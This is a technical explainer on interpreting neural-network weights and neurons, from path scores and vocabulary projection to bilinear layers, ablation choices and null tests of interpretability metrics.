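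As a remedy, they retrained the network many times on shuffled targets to see how large a score can get by chance, and dropped any input that failed to beat 95% of the chance scores. After several rounds, this left the correct three inputs but no hidden neurons, so the final scores were just ordinary weights.

Path scores are exact when the hidden neurons have no nonlinearity, because the two layers are then equivalent to a single linear layer, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes. Researchers still use both scores on networks with a nonlinearity. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* ranks genes with Olden's score, though it acknowledges that no method is a gold standard. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* uses Garson's score.

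### Naming the neurons in an image model

We could find out what each hidden neuron responds to and then read the weights between these neurons, instead of skipping over them. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the instructions make little sense until the engineer has named the values they operate on. The researchers use feature visualisations in place of names. These are images generated to activate a particular neuron strongly.

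The examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. Each weight between two of its layers connects an earlier feature to a later one at a particular horizontal and vertical offset. The weights for one pair of features form a small grid that shows where the earlier feature excites the later one and where it inhibits it. We can also pick one position in the grid and find which combination of earlier features excites the later feature there. For a neuron that detects cars, this is mostly windows towards the top and wheels towards the bottom.

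This still reads weights as measures of importance, and the problems with scale and correlated inputs remain. It also depends on the neurons being labelled correctly. If the neuron at either end of a weight responds to several unrelated things, a single image will not show which of them the weight is for.

When the connection of interest spans more than one layer, Voss and colleagues multiply the neighbouring weight matrices and ignore the nonlinearity between them, which is the same calculation as Olden's score. They call the results *expanded weights*. These can help explain what a neuron detects. For example, one neuron gets its strongest inputs from a group of neurons that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The expanded weights show that together these inputs make the neuron detect an absence of colour in the centre of its field of view.

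Expanded weights can also cancel, as they do for the absolute value. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the fine texture is on. Each gets input from some neurons that detect fine texture on the left and others that detect it on the right. A neuron two layers back that responds to fine texture excites the boundary detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the neuron appears to have almost no influence. Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the gradient on particular examples instead, or finding the largest gradient that any input could produce. Either method can show an effect that depends on context, but requires running the network.

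The number of weights also makes them hard to read. Researchers usually look at a neuron's largest weights and leave a long tail of small ones unread. Voss and colleagues don't know how much of the computation happens in that tail, but suspect it could matter for neurons with several roles. They also try summarising many weights with a few factors. Two factors, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, account for much of what a group of six neurons does. Later methods split weight matrices into learned pieces for a similar purpose. But a factor, like a neuron, can mix unrelated things. The nonlinearity also acts on neurons rather than factors, which complicates the rest of the analysis.

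### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

Some weights in a language model can be interpreted in terms of tokens, because the model's inputs and outputs are tokens. The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an *unembedding* matrix, which contains one direction for each token. The dot product of the stream with a token's direction is that token's score as the next token. A neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of its output column to the stream, so researchers can take the dot product of that column with every token's direction. If the column is (3, 0, −2), a token with the direction (1, 0, −1) gets 5 and a token with the direction (0, 1, 2) gets −4. A positive activation therefore raises the first token's score and lowers the second's.

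This *vocabulary projection* assumes that the neuron's output reaches the last step unchanged, although later layers also take it as input and may turn it into something else. Applying it to a row of incoming weights also assumes that the stream represents a token with roughly the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. This second assumption is easier to defend for models such as Gemma 2, which use the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens.

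A neuron that mixes several concepts can have a confusing list of top tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, tries to split each row or column of weights into several vectors with clearer lists. It searches for vectors whose token scores have high *kurtosis*, which measures how much a few extreme values stand out from the rest. To calculate it, we take each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power, average the results, and subtract 3 so that a bell curve gets zero. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 95, but if 500 score 1, it is −2.

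Kurtosis is used because it tends to be high in neurons that other researchers had already found to promote a single concept. The median such neuron was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis among random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and at the 95th percentile in OLMo. In OLMo 2, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis develops during training.

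For a weight vector w, ROTATE works as follows:

1. Reflect w in a random direction to get a new vector v of the same length.
2. Compute v's score for every token, and the kurtosis of those scores.
3. Adjust the reflection step by step to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w), where cos(v, w) is the cosine similarity between the two vectors and λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and staying close to w.
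4. Save the resulting v as a *vocabulary channel*. Mask the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count, and start again from w.

Avrahamy and colleagues repeat this 50 times for each weight vector. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps the search close to the neuron's actual weights. Without the masking, nearly every repetition found the same channel again. They also mask "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens appeared rarely in training and their directions have extreme lengths, so they produce high kurtosis that isn't meaningful.

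The weights of one gated neuron in Gemma 2 show that it has two roles, depending on the sign of its activation. The activation is positive on text about negation and polarity, such as comparison operators in computer code, and negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". The gate row has one channel for words like "negative" and another for "until", so the gate opens for both kinds of text. The second row of incoming weights determines the activation's sign. In the output column, some channels contain polarity words, which a positive activation promotes. Others have "wasn't", "didn't" and "until" at the negative end, so a negative activation promotes those words.

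Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels more widely, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated its neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% of features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% of random channels. In a second test, a language model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to choose the right channel description out of five. It chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights mostly removed the behaviour associated with that channel and left the neuron's other behaviour in place.

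ROTATE finds its channels without running the model, but the descriptions in these tests used activations as well as weights. The language model that wrote them was given each channel's top tokens and texts that activated it. The sparse-autoencoder features in one comparison were described by the same procedure but did worse, so the channels themselves must account for some of the advantage. However, in three of the four layers, about half of the channels failed the first test or came close to failing it.

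Reading the ordinary projection in batches of 50 tokens, starting from the top, passed the first test only 10% of the time. In a sample of 20 neurons, the median rank of a channel's top tokens in the neuron's ordinary projection was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that the ordinary projection misses. But randomly chosen tokens would have about the same median rank, so the case that the channels belong to the neuron depends on the behavioural tests.

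ROTATE's descriptions were most useful for moderately strong activations. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by how much they activated a neuron, a language model acting as judge chose ROTATE's descriptions over ones based on the neuron's strongest activations 63% to 69% of the time. For the top 100 texts, ROTATE's descriptions nearly tied with those from a method that combines strong activations with ordinary vocabulary projection.

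ROTATE can only find things that line up with tokens. Some neurons adjust the model's overall confidence or keep track of a token's position, and their weights may have little to do with any particular word. Its results also varied by layer. In Llama 3.1, 71% of the channels passed the first test in layer 18, but only about 50% did in layers 4 and 8.

### Measuring one constant on one text

Vocabulary projection can give a list of words for a neuron, but many neurons respond to the general character of a passage instead of to the current word. Attention layers supply that information by mixing in earlier tokens, and this mixing is hard to read from weights. An attention head gives each earlier token a positive score and divides it by the total, so that the shares add up to 1:

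share of token i = pᵢ c(xᵢ) / D, where D = Σ pⱼ c(xⱼ)

Here p depends on a token's position and c on which token it is. The denominator D depends on the whole text, so the effect of the word "colour" on a neuron depends on every other word in the passage.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, gets around this for six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. These heads spread their attention over many tokens, largely regardless of which tokens they are. D is therefore an average over many similar numbers and varies little from text to text. Gibson measures it on one "calibration text" and then treats it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on a neuron becomes a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, with one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by that number shows which tokens in the surrounding text raise or lower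 the neuron's pre-activation.

Gibson used this method to find hundreds of neurons that respond to context. For one neuron, the top of the list includes "UK", "favour", "centre", "colour" and "whilst", and the bottom includes "color", "mom", "gotten" and "Texas". Gibson's label for it is Commonwealth versus American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the label cannot have come from that text. The lists also contain "BBC" and "Labour" at one end and "baseball" and "GOP" at the other, so the neuron seems to respond to subject matter as well as spelling, and a British article about baseball would push its activation in opposite directions.

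On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 across neurons with the heads' true contribution, and left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It did worse on texts with an unusual number of common words such as "the" and "of". It also consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible for a neuron that responds to religious writing. Programming code has different denominators from prose, though Gibson suggests that a calibration text made of code would help.

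The method works in the first layer partly because the stream there contains only tokens and their positions. Deeper layers also receive the results of earlier computations, and Gibson leaves those layers to future work. Many newer models encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so a head's preference between two tokens can change with their positions, and p and c no longer separate neatly. The number for each token is only one contribution to the neuron's sum. The current word and the layer's other heads also contribute, and the nonlinearity acts on the total.

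### Bilinear layers

With a ReLU or similar function in the way, there is no simple formula for how inputs combine, and the only way to find out is to supply an input and see what happens, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, explain. Their proposal is to change the layer. If we remove the Swish function from a gated neuron, its activation is the product of two sums, (w · x)(v · x). The layer is then *bilinear*, like the version without a curve that Shazeer tested, and multiplying out the two sums gives an exact formula with one term for each pair of inputs:

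(w · x)(v · x) = Σ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ

The table of numbers wᵢvⱼ is the neuron's *interaction matrix*. A single bilinear neuron can compute XOR if both of its rows are (1, −1), because (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 when the inputs are equal. Its interaction matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ | −1 | 1 |

Each input adds 1 by itself, and the two entries of −1 subtract 2 when both inputs are on. The path scores for the ReLU network could not represent this interaction because they had only one number for each input.

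An output usually depends on many neurons. To get its interaction matrix, we multiply each neuron's matrix by the weight with which that neuron feeds the output, and add up the results. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the total of each pair of mirrored entries matters, so we can replace both with their average. This makes the matrix symmetric. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its *eigenvectors* e₁, e₂ and so on, each with a number called an *eigenvalue* (λ), that allow us to rewrite the output as

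output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector now contributes to the output separately, so there are no longer any pairs. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain most of the output. The XOR neuron needs only one direction, (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 2. The product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, needs two directions, whose eigenvalues have opposite signs: x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If only one input is 1, the two terms cancel.

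In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first tried this on handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Viewed as images, the main eigenvectors look like pen strokes. For the digit 5, two eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and one with a negative eigenvalue detects a curve where that stroke should be. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors also put weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to construct patterns by hand that made the network misclassify digits, which confirmed that the network depended on them.

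They also trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which a classifier outputs "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A single eigenvector contained the target picture. One direction is enough because the network squares the image's match with it, so both the picture and its negative give a large positive number. The method doesn't work on the original network's architecture, so this did not solve the original challenge.

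In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues examined a feature that becomes active on a negation such as "not" and promotes words like "good" as the next token. It depends on two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one that promotes negative words like "bad". Neither has much effect alone, but together they lead the model to promote positive words instead of negative ones. The interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, as for x₁x₂. When the feature is active, an approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.76 with its activation. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example, but in three language models, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation.

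Those features came from sparse autoencoders, which need data, so the reading did not use weights alone. It also depended on how long the autoencoder had trained. In one model, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measures of the autoencoder's quality barely changed. In shallow networks, the outputs already have names, so no autoencoder is needed.

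The eigenvectors have limits of their own. They must be perpendicular to each other, and the network's concepts may not be, so a single eigenvector could mix several of them. A bilinear layer without biases also cannot represent the effect of a single input except through squares and products. Adding biases b and c changes the activation to

(w · x + b)(v · x + c) = (w · x)(v · x) + c(w · x) + b(v · x) + bc

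which includes terms for single inputs. Pearce and colleagues found that training often made poor use of these terms.

The formula covers one layer, and stacking layers produces products of four inputs, then eight, and so on. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) found a way to compare whole networks of this kind without writing out all the products. They trained an image classifier to label any house number with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing the weights from before and after this training revealed the change and traced it to the label 9, while comparing outputs on ordinary images missed it. Their measure requires no data, but it is equivalent to averaging over random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, so it may understate differences that matter mainly on realistic inputs. In transformers, the attention layers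 also need a bilinear replacement.

All this requires bilinear layers, which deployed language models rarely have. Using them seems to reduce performance only slightly. In Pearce and colleagues' tests on a small transformer, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same amount of data, and the difference almost vanished when both versions trained for the same time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings, and proposes a new activation function that matches SwiGLU's performance while keeping the weights readable.

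A bilinear model may not need to be trained from scratch, a requirement that *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes as the main practical obstacle. Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model, TinyLlama, by gradually straightening its Swish function into a line during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its Swish, and the gap was still shrinking.

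## What evidence shows that a reading is right?

Suppose someone studies a neuron in an image classifier and concludes that it is a snow neuron. That conclusion could mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| What "snow neuron" could mean | Evidence that can support it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: its sum rises when certain earlier neurons become more active | Weights or, for inputs further back, gradients | Whether those neurons vary much on real images |
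| Drivers: in real photographs, snow is what activates it | Contributions and activations across a dataset, including moderate activations | What activates it in other datasets |
| Concept: it is active when there is snow and inactive when there isn't | Predicting its activation on new images from the word "snow" | Whether it responds to snow or to things that occur with snow, and whether later layers use it |
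| Effect: it changes what the network does with snowy images | Ablation, or setting its activation to a chosen value | What else activates it |
| Whole function: detecting snow is all it does | Replacing its activations with predictions from the description, on varied data, and comparing the network's outputs | Whether a different description would do as well |

Feucht and Bau describe a snow unit. Setting its activation to zero lowered accuracy on ski resorts, which is good evidence that the unit has an effect, but it could also respond to sand or clouds.

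### Top-activating examples

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on a large dataset and see which inputs activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model from Google, with 624,712 sentences from four collections. They found that the top sentences for unit 221 in the final layer had different themes in different collections. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, which made the unit seem easy to interpret. But those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

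Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the units' top sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Top sentences for random directions also had patterns 82% of the time, so a pattern doesn't show that the unit is special.

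Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a subject, whatever the direction represents. Some meanings carry over between collections. In 5.9% of the unit-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as the unit's activation rose, in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. If the two collections were unrelated, the figure would be about 3%.

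The result may be less damaging to interpretations of neurons inside an MLP. The units in this experiment are entries in the 768-number vector that BERT's final layer outputs for a sentence. That vector is closer to a residual stream, which has no preferred axes, than to a set of neurons that each have their own nonlinearity. The advice to check an interpretation on several datasets still applies to both.

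Top examples also cover only a small part of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of the effect, first layer | Share, last group of layers | Share, all neurons |
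|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 100 images are a sensible place to start because each has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image. But the other 49,900 of the 50,000 images account for more than 98% of the effect, and they can look quite different. For example, one neuron in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals, so someone who saw only its top images would call it a snow neuron.

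### Predicting activations

A stricter test is to use a description to predict the neuron's activations on new inputs. OpenAI researchers introduced this for language models in 2023. A model writes a description from examples, a model given only that description predicts the activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

Oikarinen and Weng adapted the test to images. Their descriptions are weighted lists of concepts, such as 3 × snow + 1 × dog. If a separate model estimates that an image has a 0.9 probability of containing snow and a 0.2 probability of containing a dog, the predicted activation is 2.9. They use different models to write the description and to test it, because a single model could make the same error about a concept both times, and the description would still get a high score.

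Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, allow a neuron to have several separate descriptions. Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect the texts that activate the neuron most, and have a language model propose everything they might have in common.
2. Split the proposal into simple conditions.
3. Group similar conditions, so that each group stands for one concept.
4. Choose a description for each group, score its predictions, and rewrite it in light of the score, about five times.

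Across three language models, this method gave between about 2 and 5.5 concepts per neuron. The rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. A linear prediction therefore explains 15% to 44% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. The groups also come from texts with high activations, so this method could also miss dog-like animals at moderate activations.

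Activations that correlate highly with a concept may be responding to something that usually accompanies it. If nearly every snowy photograph in the dataset also contains skis, "snow" and "skis" will predict the activations about equally well. Telling them apart requires images of one without the other.

It also doesn't show whether the prediction errors matter to the network. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng insert the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones:

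score = 1 − Σ|L(predicted) − L(original)| / Σ|L(average) − L(original)|

L is the network's loss on an image, and "average" means that the neuron always outputs its average activation. Suppose the loss on an image is 1.0 normally, 1.4 with the average and 1.1 with the prediction. The score for that image alone would be 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. A perfect description scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Of these tests, this one comes closest to checking a neuron's whole function, though only on the images in the dataset. If fixing the neuron at its average barely changes the loss, the score depends on tiny differences in loss.

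### Gradients

A neuron's weights give its sensitivity to the inputs of its own layer. The *gradient* gives its sensitivity to pixels or words several layers back, by listing the slope of the activation with respect to each input at one example. Multiplying each slope by the input's value gives a common attribution score. In a linear layer, this score equals the input's contribution.

With a ReLU, an input's score (its slope times its value) can misstate the effect of changing that input, even for one neuron. The example neuron from the earlier sections has weights (0.5, −1, 4) and a bias of −1. On the inputs (2, 1, 0.5), its activation is 1, and the third input's score is 4 × 0.5 = 2. But setting that input to zero lowers the activation by only 1, because the activation cannot go below zero. On the inputs (2, 1, 0.1), the neuron is inactive, so every slope and score is zero. Yet raising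 the third input from 0.1 to 0.3 would activate the neuron.

One remedy is to average the slope over a range instead of measuring it at a point. As the third input rises from 0 to 0.5, the slope is 0 until the input reaches 0.25 and 4 after that. The average slope is 2, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct change. A method called integrated gradients does this for all inputs at once, moving them together from a baseline to their actual values. The scores depend on the baseline, as they did for single layers.

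When the inputs are pixels, researchers often display the gradients as a *saliency map*, in which pixels with large gradients are bright. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several problems with these maps. They can still look plausible after someone has randomised the network's weights, and someone can alter an image so that its map changes while the prediction stays the same. A map can follow the outline of a dog convincingly even if the network has learned nothing about dogs, because the outline is already in the photograph.

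### Removing a neuron

Ablation tests a neuron's effect directly, but it requires choosing a number to replace the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, and a later neuron computes ReLU(1 − a).

| | Later neuron's output where a is normally 0 | Later neuron's output where a is normally 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 1 | 0 |
| a set to zero | 1 | 1 |
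| a set to its average, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a copied from a random input | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

Replacing the neuron's output with zero makes the neuron seem to matter only on inputs that activate it, while replacing it with the average makes it seem to matter only on inputs that don't. Resampling, which copies a value from another input, uses values the neuron does produce, whereas it never outputs 2. But resampling can introduce false information. If the neuron detects snow, the network might receive evidence of snow while processing a photograph of a beach, and the damage would include the effect of that false evidence.

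Experiments do not clearly favour one replacement value. Arora and colleagues prefer the average because zero may put a language model in an unusual state. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that using the average did more damage than using zero in image classifiers. Those networks used ReLU, so zero was probably an ordinary value for many of their units. A claim about a neuron's effect is safer if it holds for all three replacements.

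Backup neurons can also hide a neuron's effect. Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, both output 1 when there is snow, and later layers compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). When there is snow, the result is 2 − 1 = 1 with both neurons, 1 − 0 = 1 with only one, and 0 with neither. Removing the neurons one at a time would make it seem that neither matters. Removing neurons in groups, or searching for the group whose removal does the most damage, can reveal this kind of redundancy.

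### Clear responses with little effect

A neuron that responds to a single kind of thing is easy to describe, and it is tempting to assume that it is important. Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested this with a measure of *class selectivity*:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (their sum)

A unit with an average activation of 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. One study removed units one at a time from three image classifiers and compared the damage with the units' selectivity. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the third, a larger network, removing selective units was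 no more damaging than removing others.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-hit class.

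With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, the largest drop in accuracy will sometimes be due to chance. But in Zhou and colleagues' examples, the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the unit responded to. Removing a waterfall unit, for instance, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

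Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the units' average selectivity. Penalising selectivity raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%. In another, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. The penalty mostly suppressed selectivity in combinations of units too, rather than merely moving it there from single units.

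*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests on this basis that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. That seems too strong, because the experiments show only that a network can do without selective units. A network that has them may still depend on them, as the bed unit shows. Class selectivity is also a poor measure of how clear a unit's meaning is. A unit that detects wheels would be active for cars, buses and bicycles, so it would score lower than one that responds only to cars.

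Language models also have features that respond clearly but have little effect. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, compares features from a learned dictionary, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Two features that generally respond to the word "green" were active when a model was asked the colour of grass, and both promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

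The two features were connected to different later features. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for colour codes in web design, and suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green. To find such connections, Goel and colleagues weight each one by how often its two features are active together. The results therefore depend on data as well as on the model's weights, as do the standardised weights discussed earlier.

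They then assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar top-activating examples, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a particular prompt. A language model had to rank the features by how likely they were to change the answer. Its average score was 0.457 when it saw only the top-activating examples, on a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and 0.5 is chance. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The poor result from examples alone is partly by design, since the groups were chosen to have similar examples. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

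### The same test on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for the number of places it tested, found brain activity related to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends similar checks for neural networks. In a *null test*, researchers apply their whole method to a system that cannot contain what they are looking for and check whether the method still detects it.

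Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
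- the same, except that the model keeps the learned vectors that represent tokens
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model receives new random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word looks different every time

In the main experiments, each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Each was trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model described each feature. The model was then given texts with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature.

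In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomised versions did somewhat worse in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

The descriptions of the random networks' features could still be correct. One feature was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can find. A high score therefore does not show that the network has learned something. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. The trained model therefore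 contained more abstract features, but the average score did not reveal them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In their mildest version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This autoencoder explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal one. They report that the restricted autoencoders scored close to normal ones on predicting activations from descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

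The restricted autoencoders are less random than these numbers suggest. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to whatever other direction training moves it towards, whereas two random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. With completely fixed random directions, the explained variance fell to 58%, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Those tests can therefore distinguish a normal autoencoder from a random one, but not from a mostly random one. The concept-detection test did worse, because fixed random directions matched the normal autoencoder in some settings. With over 73,000 features to choose from, one may fit a concept by chance.

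Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Several explanations that pass

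Even if an explanation of what a network has learned passes every test, a different explanation might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value depends on the neuron's activation. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Next, they took two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could play the role of each gate. They tested each match by changing the neurons and checking whether the output changed as it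 should if the match were right. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

These networks are tiny and their inputs have only four basic combinations, so many different explanations fit. A language model has far more varied inputs, which could rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts from which to build alternatives. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

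They note that having several explanations may not matter if each one is useful for prediction or control. The XOR network from the previous section shows when it does matter. It computes h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ is 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two inputs are on. We could interpret h₁ as OR (true when at least one input is on) or as a count of the inputs that are on. Since h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are on, both interpretations predict the right output for all four combinations of inputs.

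To tell the OR and counting interpretations of h₁ apart, we can copy h₁ from a run with both inputs on into a run with only one input on. OR is true in both runs, so under the OR interpretation the output should stay at 1. Under the counting interpretation it should rise to 2, and it does, because h₁ is now 2 and h₂ is still 0. But if we checked only whether the output was above 0.5, both interpretations would pass.

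## Does each neuron stand for one concept?

When we test a description such as "snow", we assume that a single neuron is a sensible thing to describe. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought other directions in a layer's space had clearer meanings than neurons did. Several studies from 2026 argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

### Why the neurons' axes are special

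A layer has a *privileged basis* if its arithmetic treats some axes differently from other directions. An MLP's nonlinearity does this with the neurons' axes, which makes training more likely to align features with them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent two features, A and B. It could give each feature its own neuron, or it could spread both features over the pair, with A as (1, 1) and B as (1, −1). A later layer could compute A as half the sum of the two activations and B as half their difference. In a purely linear network, spreading the features would work just as well as giving each its own neuron.

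| | Pre-activations | After ReLU | A recovered | B recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own neurons, only A active | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Own neurons, only B active | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Spread out, only A active | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Spread out, only B active | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the later layer computes half of each feature even though only B was present. A feature with its own neuron also has its own bias, so lowering A's bias by 0.2 removes weak, accidental evidence for A without affecting B.

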